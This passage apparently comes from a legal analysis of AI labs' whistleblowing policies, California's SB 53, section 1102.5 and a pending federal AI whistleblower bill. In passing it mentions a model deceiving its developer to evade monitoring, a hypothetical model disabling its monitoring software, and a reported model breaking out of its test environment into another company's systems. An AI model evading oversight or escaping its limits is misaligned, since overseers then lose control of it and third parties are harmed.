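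According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI replied that its policy was never intended to bar disclosures to regulators. Even if that is right, it does not answer the notice allegation, because a company can permit every disclosure and still require notice of each one, as Activision did. The reply may not fully answer the consent allegation either, since a good policy does not excuse a restriction in another document, as at Guggenheim.

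ABC News reported that neither OpenAI nor the SEC immediately responded to questions about the letter. No SEC order against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may never have opened one, may have closed one without action, or may still be investigating. If the usual five-year limit on civil penalties applies, the SEC could seek them until 2029 over agreements signed in early 2024.

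Separately, Senator Grassley's staff asked OpenAI's staff for records twice in July, and on 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman. Grassley asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and the basis and outcome of each.

Grassley's remaining question, the most useful to a drafter, was how many requests OpenAI had received from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities. He also asked for all records of each request, including which authority was involved, what the employee meant to disclose and whether OpenAI had permitted it. A lab with a contact-reporting rule would create similar records even if it never refused anyone, and it might have to explain to a senator why it had a list of employees who had contacted the government.

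### OpenAI's policy on outside reports

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, which was three pages long. The thirteen-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 12 January 2026, replaced it. The new policy covers employees, interns, agents and outside workers who provide services to the company.

OpenAI's wording on consent and advance notice is good. The company tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and "do not need to notify OpenAI in advance". It promises to protect them from retaliation if they report in good faith. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, so employees don't need proof before they write to a regulator.

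The list of outside authorities is also broad, covering the SEC, the federal agencies for employment discrimination and labour relations, law enforcement, Congress, and any national, state or local body that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. OpenAI mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety issues. Naming Congress helps because an employee or a security officer might not think of a legislator as an "authority".

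The words "in advance" leave open whether an employee must tell OpenAI afterwards. If a security handbook gave staff five business days to report any contact with a government official, the engineer who emailed a regulator about false test results could send the email on Monday, file the form on Friday and comply with both documents. The appendix for the United Arab Emirates has the same gap, because it lets staff approach the authorities there "without notifying OpenAI first". The revised wording at KBR and Guggenheim does not have this gap.

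This does not show that OpenAI requires notice afterwards. An employee's lawyer could argue that "always free" rules out such a duty, and Rule 21F-17 might forbid it anyway for contacts with the SEC. But a drafter who borrows OpenAI's sentence would do better to write that employees need not notify the company "before or after" a report.

OpenAI also leaves open whether staff must answer questions about their outside reports. When it receives an allegation of misconduct, its Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal team usually leads the investigation, gathers documents and interviews those involved. Suppose an investigator looking into a leak asks the engineer whether she has spoken to anyone outside the company. The policy protects her from retaliation for contacting the regulator, but it neither states that she may decline to mention the contact nor bars the investigator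 from asking.

An employee would have more protection if she used OpenAI's own Integrity Line, which has accepted anonymous reports since April 2024, than if she went to an outside authority. The company promises that it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that it will send follow-up questions through the line without revealing who she is. OpenAI makes no similar promise of anonymity to employees who report outside the company.

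Some protected contacts fall outside the wording. The engineer's email asked only whom she should talk to, which may or may not count as "reporting concerns". Neither her own lawyer nor an independent safety organisation fits the definition of an outside authority. Leaving out safety organisations matters in practice. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that one of three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to such groups, while OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

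The policy also lacks a clause giving it priority over other documents. OpenAI lists its employee handbooks as related reading but does not state which takes precedence if they conflict. A single sentence stating that the right to report externally overrides every other rule would prevent the kind of conflict that arose at Guggenheim.

### Media leaks and the duty to report colleagues

OpenAI expects staff to report conduct by others that might violate company policies. Some of its examples involve contact with outsiders, although it does not call any part of the policy a contact-reporting rule. Under confidential information, it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks". Under conflicts of interest, it lists self-dealing and "undisclosed activities, or relationships".

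A duty to report colleagues can reveal a source even if she never has to report herself. If someone on the engineer's team notices that she has been messaging a journalist, he may suspect a media leak. He does not have to be sure before he reports it, because OpenAI asks people who are unsure whether something is misconduct to "tell us anyway". That advice is reasonable for bribery or unsafe working conditions, but it also encourages staff to report a colleague's contact with a journalist when that contact may be protected.

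The engineer's choice of email account could also cause trouble. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include using "non-approved communication channels", listed under business records, and the unauthorised use of alternative channels, listed under security. Both are presumably meant to keep company business on company systems. Still, a colleague who saw her write to the regulator from her personal email could report the channel without mentioning the regulator, and an investigation would then reveal whom she had written to.

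The reference to undisclosed relationships implies that staff must disclose some relationships to the company, but OpenAI does not specify which ones in the policy. The duty may cover only financial interests and family ties to suppliers, as is common in conflict-of-interest rules. A broader version could also cover a friendship with a reporter or a congressional aide.

OpenAI makes an exception for legally protected conduct in one of the neighbouring items but not in these. It counts taking documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law". The media-leaks item has no such exception, although the word "unauthorized" and the protection for outside reports might supply one. OpenAI (2026) stated the general position more carefully when it announced the policy, writing that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures".

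The appendix for the European Union shows why the exception belongs in the list itself. In the appendix, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society in limited circumstances. An employee may qualify if she has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also qualify if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence. A call to a newspaper in Dublin could therefore be a protected disclosure under the appendix but look like a media leak to a colleague, who is unlikely to know what she has already reported or to whom.

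### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at frontier labs, had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI its recommendations. In a preliminary assessment of the changes, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier lab. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the changes.

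AIWI approved of the Compliance team's larger role, the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new deadlines. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But AIWI found nothing that made the promises against retaliation legally enforceable beyond existing statutes, and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from the legal department and senior management. It also found no way to appeal and no commitment to report to the board on how the system performs.

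One of its criticisms applies directly to contact reports. Outside the European Union, OpenAI does not promise to get a whistleblower's consent before sharing information that could identify her. It shares that information only with people who need to know, but it decides who those people are.

AIWI mostly examined how well the policy works for someone who reports internally. It did not discuss notice after an outside report, questions about outside contacts or the media-leaks item. A good score from AIWI is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's wording would be safe to use as an exemption clause in a contact-reporting rule.

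AIWI advised employees to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even internally. It cited research by Kohn and others that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't establish that internal reporting is riskier, because far more people may report internally. But it suggests that a lab cannot assume an employee is safe from retaliation once the company knows about her concern.

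### Anthropic and the other labs

In November 2025 Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), though it had described its internal policy in the institute's survey. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also summarised its whistleblowing arrangements. In December Anthropic published a policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of its models, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

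Anthropic's scope is narrower than OpenAI's, which includes fraud, harassment and any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm. A contact-reporting exemption modelled on Anthropic's scope would protect an employee who told a regulator that the company had skipped a test required by the framework, but perhaps not one who reported that it had misled investors. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its internal policy protects external reporting, but this does not settle whether employees must tell the company about such a report.

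The Future of Life Institute's wider comparison, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), has the same problem. Labs listed direct disclosure to a statutory or supervisory authority among their reporting channels, but their answers on the form do not show whether an employee can use that channel without telling anyone at the company, which she would need to know.

AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies by 27 January 2026. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, which includes such protections.

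Publishing a lab's rules would let employees and outsiders find gaps like the one left by "in advance", but it would not show that the rules are sound. AIWI rates transparency separately from content, so a company can score well on transparency with a poor policy.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. As part of the campaign, AIWI had asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. If the company had required employees to report all approaches from outsiders, everyone who received that question would have had to report it.

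## Checking a reporting rule against California law and other AI whistleblower statutes

Rule 21F-17 does not help an employee who thinks her lab's newest model is dangerous but has no reason to believe that anyone deceived investors. If she works in California, the state's Labor Code may. The sections added by SB 53 cover certain grave dangers even if the company has broken no law, but only for staff whose jobs concern those dangers. The older section 1102.5 covers employees generally, but only if they suspect a violation of the law. Both statutes also forbid employers to adopt rules that "prevent" a disclosure. The SEC's rule forbids anyone to "impede" one, and a duty to report a conversation afterwards might impede a disclosure without preventing it.

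### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties, according to *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide from the California legal publisher CEB.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definitions. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute lists four kinds of incident:

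- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death, injury or property damage results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

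"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and from information that people can easily find elsewhere.

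Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, protects a covered employee who discloses information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency requirements. She may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

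The list leaves out every other state agency. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers must give the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments. An employee who thought a summary played down a danger might therefore write to that office, but section 1107.1 would not protect her for doing so if the company had broken no law.

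The same section forbids a developer from adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that "prevents" a covered employee from making one of these disclosures. Adopting such a rule breaks the law even if the developer never enforces it. The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing at least once a year. A lab that sent this notice and then told staff in security training to report every contact with a government official would give them contradictory instructions.

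Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee who reports receives monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a report. Companies often hire an outside firm to run these channels. If a contact-reporting rule applied to every outsider, an employee who used a channel run by an outside firm would have to tell the security team that she had used it.

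SB 53 provides anonymity only for reports made to the company. It does not expressly give an employee the right to keep a report to the Attorney General secret from her employer.

### Remedies under SB 53

An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A contact log could hurt the company's case, because it would show when the company learned of her call. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her attorney's fees.

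*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example of how hard retaliation can be to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. SB 53's burden of proof would help someone in her position only if she were a covered employee reporting a danger the law covers, and few child-safety concerns would involve 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

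A covered employee who sues can also ask for a temporary court order. The court must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the section. An appeal does not suspend the order. Since adopting a rule that prevents disclosure is itself a violation, an employee could presumably use this procedure to stop a lab from enforcing a contact-reporting rule before it punishes anyone.

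### Section 1102.5 and the employee who may disclose

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She can take it to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The section also protects her if she testifies before a public body conducting an inquiry. These protections apply whether or not reporting the problem is part of her job.

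The most important part of section 1102.5 for a contact-reporting rule bars an employer from retaliating because it "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". Suppose the engineer who knows about the false test results reports that she has called a law firm known for representing whistleblowers. She has not told any agency about the results, but a manager who reads the entry could easily conclude that she is about to. If he dismisses her for that reason, section 1102.5 protects her. Paul Somers lost his Dodd-Frank claim because he had not reported to the SEC before his dismissal. An engineer in California could avoid that outcome if her complaint concerned a suspected violation of law.

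The clause, however, applies only "if the employee has reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation. If a whistleblower's colleague follows the reporting rule and discloses a dinner with an old friend who now works for the Attorney General, a manager might wrongly conclude that the colleague was the source of the complaint. The colleague may know of no violation, and the lab could argue that the section therefore does not cover him. A contact log might thus leave a wrongly suspected employee with less protection than the actual whistleblower.

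An employer also may not retaliate against an employee because a family member has made a protected disclosure, or because the employer believes one has. If a lab copied SEAD 3 and asked staff about marriages and flatmates as well as outside contacts, its records could link a suspected whistleblower to a husband or sister who also works there.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the words "may disclose". It forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information. An employee therefore has a weaker claim than the engineer if she gives advance notice that she will write to the Attorney General about a lawful but catastrophic danger and loses her job the next day. She could argue that the notice was itself a protected disclosure if she explained the danger in it and gave it to someone with authority over her or to a covered employee with power to investigate. She would have little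 to support that argument if the notice form covered only the date and the agency's name.

The penalty for breaking section 1102.5 is up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, in addition to other remedies such as a claim for lost pay. The state's Labor Commissioner must consider the chilling effect on other staff when setting the amount. The penalty goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation, so it is better suited to a wrongful dismissal than to a rule that nobody has yet enforced.

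### Does a duty to report afterwards "prevent" disclosure?

A consent clause plainly prevents disclosure. A duty to give advance notice probably does too, since it forbids any disclosure the employee has not first announced. It is much harder to decide whether a duty to report afterwards prevents disclosure.

In ordinary English, to prevent something is to stop it from happening. If the engineer emails the Attorney General on Monday and has until the following Monday to tell her employer, the email arrives before her report is due. A lab could add that California's legislature addressed deterrence explicitly in other provisions. The words "chilling effect" appear in SB 53's provision on court orders and in section 1102.5's provision on penalties, but not in either statute's ban on rules. If the company punishes her after reading the report, the separate ban on retaliation already gives her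 a remedy. Commissioner Peirce objected to the Activision order on the ground that a duty to notify the company concerns only communications with the company, and that objection would be more persuasive under "prevent" than it was under "impede".

The engineer's lawyer could reply that no rule physically stops anyone from sending an email. Even a flat ban works only because employees fear the consequences of breaking it, so "prevent" has to include some kinds of deterrence. The reporting rule also makes it impossible for an employee who obeys it to make a disclosure without her employer knowing, and she might be unwilling to make any other kind. The statute's purpose also supports this reading. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice that a California state university displays for its staff, says the state's policy is "to encourage employees to notify" the authorities. The legislature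 also protected employees whom the employer merely suspects of disclosing information, which suggests it understood how dangerous the employer's knowledge can be.

Both sides could cite SB 53's anonymous internal channel. The employee could argue that lawmakers who thought anonymity was necessary inside the company were unlikely to let the company demand the names of people who went outside it. The lab could answer that the legislature provided for anonymity where it wanted to and did not mention it elsewhere.

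The lab's argument is strongest when the disclosure is a single message, but few complaints end with one email. The agency replies, asks for documents and arranges an interview, and this may continue for months. If the engineer must report her first email within five business days, the company learns of the inquiry before she has handed over most of her evidence, and it can cut off her access to the test results. The duty to report afterwards therefore works as advance notice of everything she has yet to send. A form that also asked for the "current status" of the contact, as SEAD 3's media report does, would make the lab's position even harder to defend.

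Neither statute defines "prevent". Courts have had little time to interpret SB 53's sections, which took effect only in January 2026, but a decision on the similar wording of section 1102.5 would probably guide them. Before relying on either argument, a lab should have its lawyers check whether a California court or the Attorney General has ruled on the point. On the wording alone, the lab has a reasonable argument for a narrow duty to report finished conversations, but a weak one for a duty that covers an inquiry still in progress.

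Section 1102.5 does not apply to rules that implement the confidentiality of trade secrets. Model weights and training methods are often trade secrets, so a lab could also argue that its contact-reporting rule is exempt because it protects them. The exception better fits a rule against sending weights to outsiders, because the fact that an employee called the Attorney General is not a trade secret. If the exception covered every rule with a security purpose, an employer could avoid much of the statute by presenting its policies as security measures. Section 1107.1 has no trade-secret exception, so the argument would fail regardless against a covered employee relying on SB 53.

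### A researcher, a data-centre engineer and a contractor

Suppose an alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, discovers that a model in use inside the lab has been disabling its monitoring software, and her managers keep the model running. If her job includes testing models for this behaviour, she is very likely a covered employee. If she does long-term theoretical work, the lab could say that she studies the risk but isn't "responsible" for it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, calls the scope of "covered employee" ambiguous.

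Even if SB 53 covers her, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the model creates a specific and substantial danger on the scale the statute requires. A model that evades its monitors could do so, but she would have to show how that behaviour could plausibly lead to mass injury or enormous damage. Section 1102.5 may be easier to use. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and if the lab has illegally failed to report this one, she can rely on that section whatever her job is.

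The data-centre engineer, who maintains the servers that hold the model weights, notices that anyone with a maintenance badge can reach them. If his job includes controlling access to the weights, he has a fair argument that he manages the risk of a critical safety incident. If he looks after the cooling system, he probably does not, and in that case his protection depends on what the lab has told the public. SB 53 restricts false or misleading statements by developers, so if the lab has published a framework describing strict physical controls that he knows don't exist, he can report a suspected violation to any government agency under section 1102.5. If the lab promised nothing specific and has merely been careless, the weakness may be serious without breaking any law, and California gives him little protection for telling the government about it.

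The contractor is a freelancer whom the lab hires for a month to test whether a model will help design a biological weapon. Her work closely fits the definition of a covered employee, but she is not an employee. Section 1102.5 also protects only employees, though it treats a company that uses a labour contractor's workers as an employer. A tester on a staffing agency's payroll could therefore have a claim against both the lab and the agency. Neither statute would protect a truly independent freelancer, although California law may classify her as an employee whatever her contract says. Rule 21F-17 would still protect her communications with the SEC, since it covers any "individual".

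Employees' rights can also depend on where they work. LawAI notes that California's whistleblower law covers only employees whose employment contracts come under California law, so the same researcher might have different rights in the lab's London or New York office. To tell whether the law protected a reported contact, a security officer would have to know the researcher's duties, the law governing her contract, the content of her complaint and who received it. He could hardly learn all this without questioning her. An exemption limited to "covered employees" would be hard to apply for the same reason, and it would leave out the data-centre engineer even when section 1102.5 protects him.

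### How amendments narrowed SB 53

According to a California Legislature bill analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have protected any employee who reported that the developer's activities posed a "critical risk". The enacted version protects reports of dangers that involve no violation only when they come from covered employees. The Assembly analysis lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the amendments, and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

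Critics object that these changes excluded people who may be the first to see a problem. Sayidali and her co-authors, including AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, also criticise the catastrophic threshold. They give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have struggled to show that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property, even though a break-in at another company is serious.

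SB 53 did not take away anyone's existing rights. It expressly preserves section 1102.5, including for non-covered employees who want to report violations of SB 53 itself. LawAI describes two tiers of protection, one for all employees who report violations and another for covered employees who report catastrophic risks without a violation. The enacted text is also broader than the earlier version in one respect. It protects reports of any violation of the transparency chapter, while the earlier version protected reports of false or misleading statements about critical risk. Another amendment limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. This probably excludes few employees, because anyone who assesses the risk that weights will be stolen is also assessing the risk of harm from the theft.

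This answer works for reports of violations, but it does not help a data-centre engineer who reports a lawful danger, or a freelance tester who reports anything. The Right to Warn signatories complained in 2024 that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal, and SB 53 addresses that complaint only for employees in particular jobs.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect all three of these people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The Office of Senator Coons (2025) listed sponsors from both parties and a companion bill in the House.

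The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report an AI-related violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require a minimum number of casualties. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for government employees for decades.

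It would also protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", defined as a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The data-centre engineer's open server room fits that definition. Such reports would pose a problem for a contact-reporting rule, because an employee who told the government that her lab was failing to keep out spies would have to report the conversation to the security team she was complaining about.

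An employee could take her concern to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court before a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act deals with restrictive agreements less directly than Rule 21F-17 or SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the legislation, but the bill does not separately ban rules that prevent or impede disclosure. Instead, it bars any contract, policy or condition of employment from waiving or altering the employee's rights, and it forbids compulsory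 arbitration.

A lab could therefore adopt a contact-reporting rule without breaking this law, but might break it by enforcing the rule. If the lab dismissed the engineer for not reporting that she had emailed a regulator, it would say it had punished her for breaking a security rule that applies to every employee, not for sending the email. She would answer that the bill gives her a right to provide the information without conditions, and that a policy requiring her to report the contact would alter that right. She seems to have the better argument, though the bill would be clearer if it banned such rules outright.

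In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. Grassley's 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credited the amendment with adding them. They considered Grassley's bill stronger than the whistleblower provisions of the Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft.

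On 14 July, a Senate vote to begin considering the defence bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes required. Floor debate had still not begun in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure quickly unless a senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, since Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that separate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled by 29 September.

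Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation, but considers its timing and scope uncertain with a Republican in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce this bill unless it passes by early January 2027.

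### New York and Illinois

New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, issued an industry-wide alert, summarised by Mondaq, encouraging people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. An employee who used the portal and then obeyed a rule to report all contact with government officials would lose much of the benefit of that confidentiality. Mondaq also warned companies that acting against someone who "may be considering filing" a complaint carries significant legal risk. A contact log is an obvious way for a company to learn that someone is considering a complaint.

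The RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq describes duties to publish safety measures and report incidents promptly, which the Attorney General can enforce in court, but mentions no whistleblower provision. So an employee would probably rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers violations of law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

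Section 740 generally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to raise the problem with a supervisor before she goes to a public body, so that the company has a chance to fix it. There are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger and for cases where she reasonably fears that the supervisor would destroy evidence. The requirement entitles the company to hear about the problem, but not to hear that she has contacted the Attorney General, so a lab should not cite section 740 as a reason for demanding a contact report.

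Illinois's general Whistleblower Act forbids any rule "preventing an employee from disclosing information" about a suspected violation to a government or law enforcement agency. A lab with staff there would therefore face the same argument as in California over whether a duty to report the contact afterwards prevents disclosure.

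## Contacts with lawmakers, journalists, lawyers and outside safety groups

Before contacting a government agency, an employee with doubts about her lab may talk to a congressional aide she knows, reply to a reporter's message, or ask a friend at a safety organisation whether her worry makes sense. American law treats these contacts very differently, so a rule requiring employees to report dealings with "outsiders" can be lawful when applied to one of them and unlawful when applied to another.

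### Members of Congress

Federal civil servants have a statutory right to give information to Congress. Employees of private companies have a similar right only if a law covers their employer and the subject of their disclosure, and names Congress as a recipient.

One such law, Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects information given to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", as well as reports to a supervisor or a federal agency. The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting certain kinds of fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on defrauding shareholders. If the engineer's lab showed its false test results to investors, she could take them to a senator. If only a regulator saw them, her claim to protection would be much weaker.

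Section 806 applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, and to subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. Google DeepMind qualifies through Alphabet, but courts have generally refused to apply the section to people who work abroad, as many of its staff do. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have had no listed shares in early October 2026. If either went public, its staff would gain this protection even if its reporting rule stayed the same, so a drafter should check the company's status. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the section to employees of a public company's private contractors. An engineer at a private lab that supplies a listed company could try to claim protection under that decision, but lower courts have tended to read it narrowly.

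Section 806 forbids retaliation but has no separate ban on rules that impede a disclosure. A public company could therefore adopt a rule requiring staff to report calls to Congress, but enforcing it would expose the company to retaliation claims. No company policy can waive an employee's rights under the section. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee need not prove that her employer meant to retaliate, only that her protected report contributed to the dismissal. A company that dismissed an employee for failing to declare a call to a senator would struggle to argue that the call had played no part.

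Two other statutes may matter more at private labs. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees, and section 4701 of title 10 does the same for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Both cover reports to members of Congress, representatives of congressional committees, inspectors general and the officials who oversee the contract. The employee may report a breach of law related to the contract, gross mismanagement or waste, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The wording does not require that danger to be related to the contract, although a lab would probably argue that it must be. An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, and can later sue in federal court.

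In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These statutes could cover much of the industry, depending on which contracts are still active. They exclude disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies. A separate law covers those agencies' contractors, but it protects reports to Congress only if they are made to the intelligence committees or their members.

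Like section 806, the contractor statutes forbid retaliation and do not allow a company policy to waive the employee's rights. A standard clause in federal contracts goes further by barring contractors from requiring confidentiality agreements that prohibit "or otherwise restrict" reports of waste, fraud or abuse to a federal agency's investigators, though it does not mention Congress. "Restrict" is broader than California's "prevent", and could well cover a duty to report the conversation to the company.

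At a private lab with no federal contract, an employee who told a senator about a lawful but dangerous model might have no federal protection.

### State legislators

California's whistleblower statutes do not name legislators. SB 53 lists the Attorney General and federal authorities, so it does not cover reports to a state senator, and a court would have to decide whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". Section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public inquiry, which probably includes testimony to a legislative committee. It less clearly protects a private email to one assembly member, because a legislator's office is not obviously a "government agency". New York's section 740 is clearer because it counts Congress, state legislatures and their individual members and staff as public bodies.

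Section 1101 of California's Labor Code, which a security team could easily overlook, also forbids employers from adopting any rule "tending to control or direct" their employees' political activities. A researcher who writes to her state senator in support of an AI bill is engaging in political activity, whether or not she reports any wrongdoing. If she has to tell her employer, which may be lobbying against the same bill, she could reasonably argue that the rule tends to control that activity. Many lab employees engage in this kind of politics. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, published in the newsletter thezvi, quoted Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, as writing that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the government to pace AI development. She guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

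### Lawyers

Attorney-client privilege protects what the engineer tells a lawyer to get legal advice, even if she never hires him. Courts generally do not extend it to the fact that she consulted a lawyer, his name or the date they spoke, so a form that asked only for a name and a date would not necessarily breach the privilege. If the form also asked for the nature and purpose of the contact, as SEAD 3's media report does, she would have to reveal part of the advice she was seeking.

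A duty to report only a contact's name would still undermine Rule 21F-17. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous whistleblower who wants an award must submit the tip through a lawyer. If the engineer has to tell her security team that she has hired a firm known for representing whistleblowers, the company can guess that she is going to the SEC.

She also needs to show the lawyer her evidence, which may contain trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) protects anyone from liability under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This protection applies even if no agency has opened a case. The phrase "Federal, State, or local government official" seems broad enough to include elected legislators, whom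 the California lists leave out.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to a journalist or a safety group, or reports of a danger that involves no violation of law. It blocks claims under trade-secret law but does not stop the lab from dismissing the employee, and it does not excuse breaking into files she had no right to open. It also does not always end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim at the outset because he had not yet shown that he met the conditions for immunity.

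An employer must mention the Defend Trade Secrets Act's whistleblower immunity in any agreement with an employee or contractor that governs confidential information, or refer in the agreement to a policy that does. If it does neither, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the Act. A lab that puts its contact-reporting duty into a confidentiality agreement should therefore include the notice in that agreement. Staff would learn from the notice that they may take evidence to a lawyer, which would contradict a rule requiring them to clear or report the meeting.

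### Journalists

No general American law protects a private-sector employee who takes a safety concern to a journalist. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private lab can dismiss someone for giving an interview unless a particular statute forbids it.

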